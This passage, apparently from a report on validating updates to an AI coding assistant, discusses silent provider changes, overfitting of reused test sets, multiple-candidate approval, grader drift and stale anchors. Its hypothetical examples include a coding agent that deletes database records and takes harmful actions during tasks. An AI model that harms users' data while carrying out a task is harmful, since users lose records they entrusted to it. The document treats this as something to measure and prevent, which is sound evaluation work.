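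The provider can also change a model without withdrawing it. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which suggested a silent change in the provider's infrastructure. One failure is weak evidence, but such changes could cause a loss that no comparison between configurations would show. Suppose an update by the provider raises the harm rate of every configuration by 0.6 pp. The anchor now causes harm in 2.6% of tasks, a candidate that matches it passes, and users suffer 600 more harmful actions a month. Of the limits in the table, only the absolute one can detect this increase, and a cap of 3% would miss it. The developer should therefore include the anchor in its regular checks for unannounced changes.

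### When the test tasks age

A fixed set of tasks makes results comparable over time, but developers gradually learn how to pass it. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer that tested 50 updates on the same 100 cases and used each result to choose the next update. All the updates were worse than the original model, but without any correction the developer had a 75% chance of approving at least one. The developer also concluded that accuracy had improved by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, when it had fallen by 0.025.

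Telling the developer only whether each update had passed and dividing the permitted chance of error among the tests prevented most of these errors. This kept the chance of approving any bad update at the intended 10%. Dividing it equally was safe but too strict. In a second simulation, where most updates were good, equal division approved two updates on average, while the best of the more flexible methods approved 5.5.

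Testing many candidates at once can cause the same problem, even if the developer learns nothing from earlier results. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated tests of 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. The search approved at least one of them in 97.5% of trials without a correction for the number of candidates, and in 3.0% with one. The coding assistant's developer can avoid most of this problem by choosing among candidates with one set of tasks and running the final test on a new set.

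*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of tasks and a fresh one. The permanent set can show that an old failure has returned. The fresh set is better evidence for approval, because nobody has tuned the candidate to it and it can reflect how people use the product now. The developer should run the anchor on the fresh tasks too, because, as Lonkar points out, losses measured on different mixes of tasks cannot simply be added together.

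Graders can also become less reliable, because each update may change the style of an agent's output. In Lonkar's simulation, the grader overrated every new version's main performance by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least one harmful update passed in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten updates. When the simulation checked the grader against a more trustworthy method for each update, no harmful update passed. With 5,000 tasks for the test and 5,000 for the check, this approach rejected about a third of the good updates, but with 20,000 for each it accepted them all.

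Even with fresh tasks and a sound grader, an old anchor can become too easy to match. Suppose customers start using a new kind of database that the original scaffold handles badly, deleting records in 5% of the tasks that involve it. A new scaffold with the same deletion rate would stay within the budget for those tasks, just as poor updates looked acceptable compared with the weak first version under Baseline. The developer should set an absolute limit for the new tasks and choose another anchor that can meet it.
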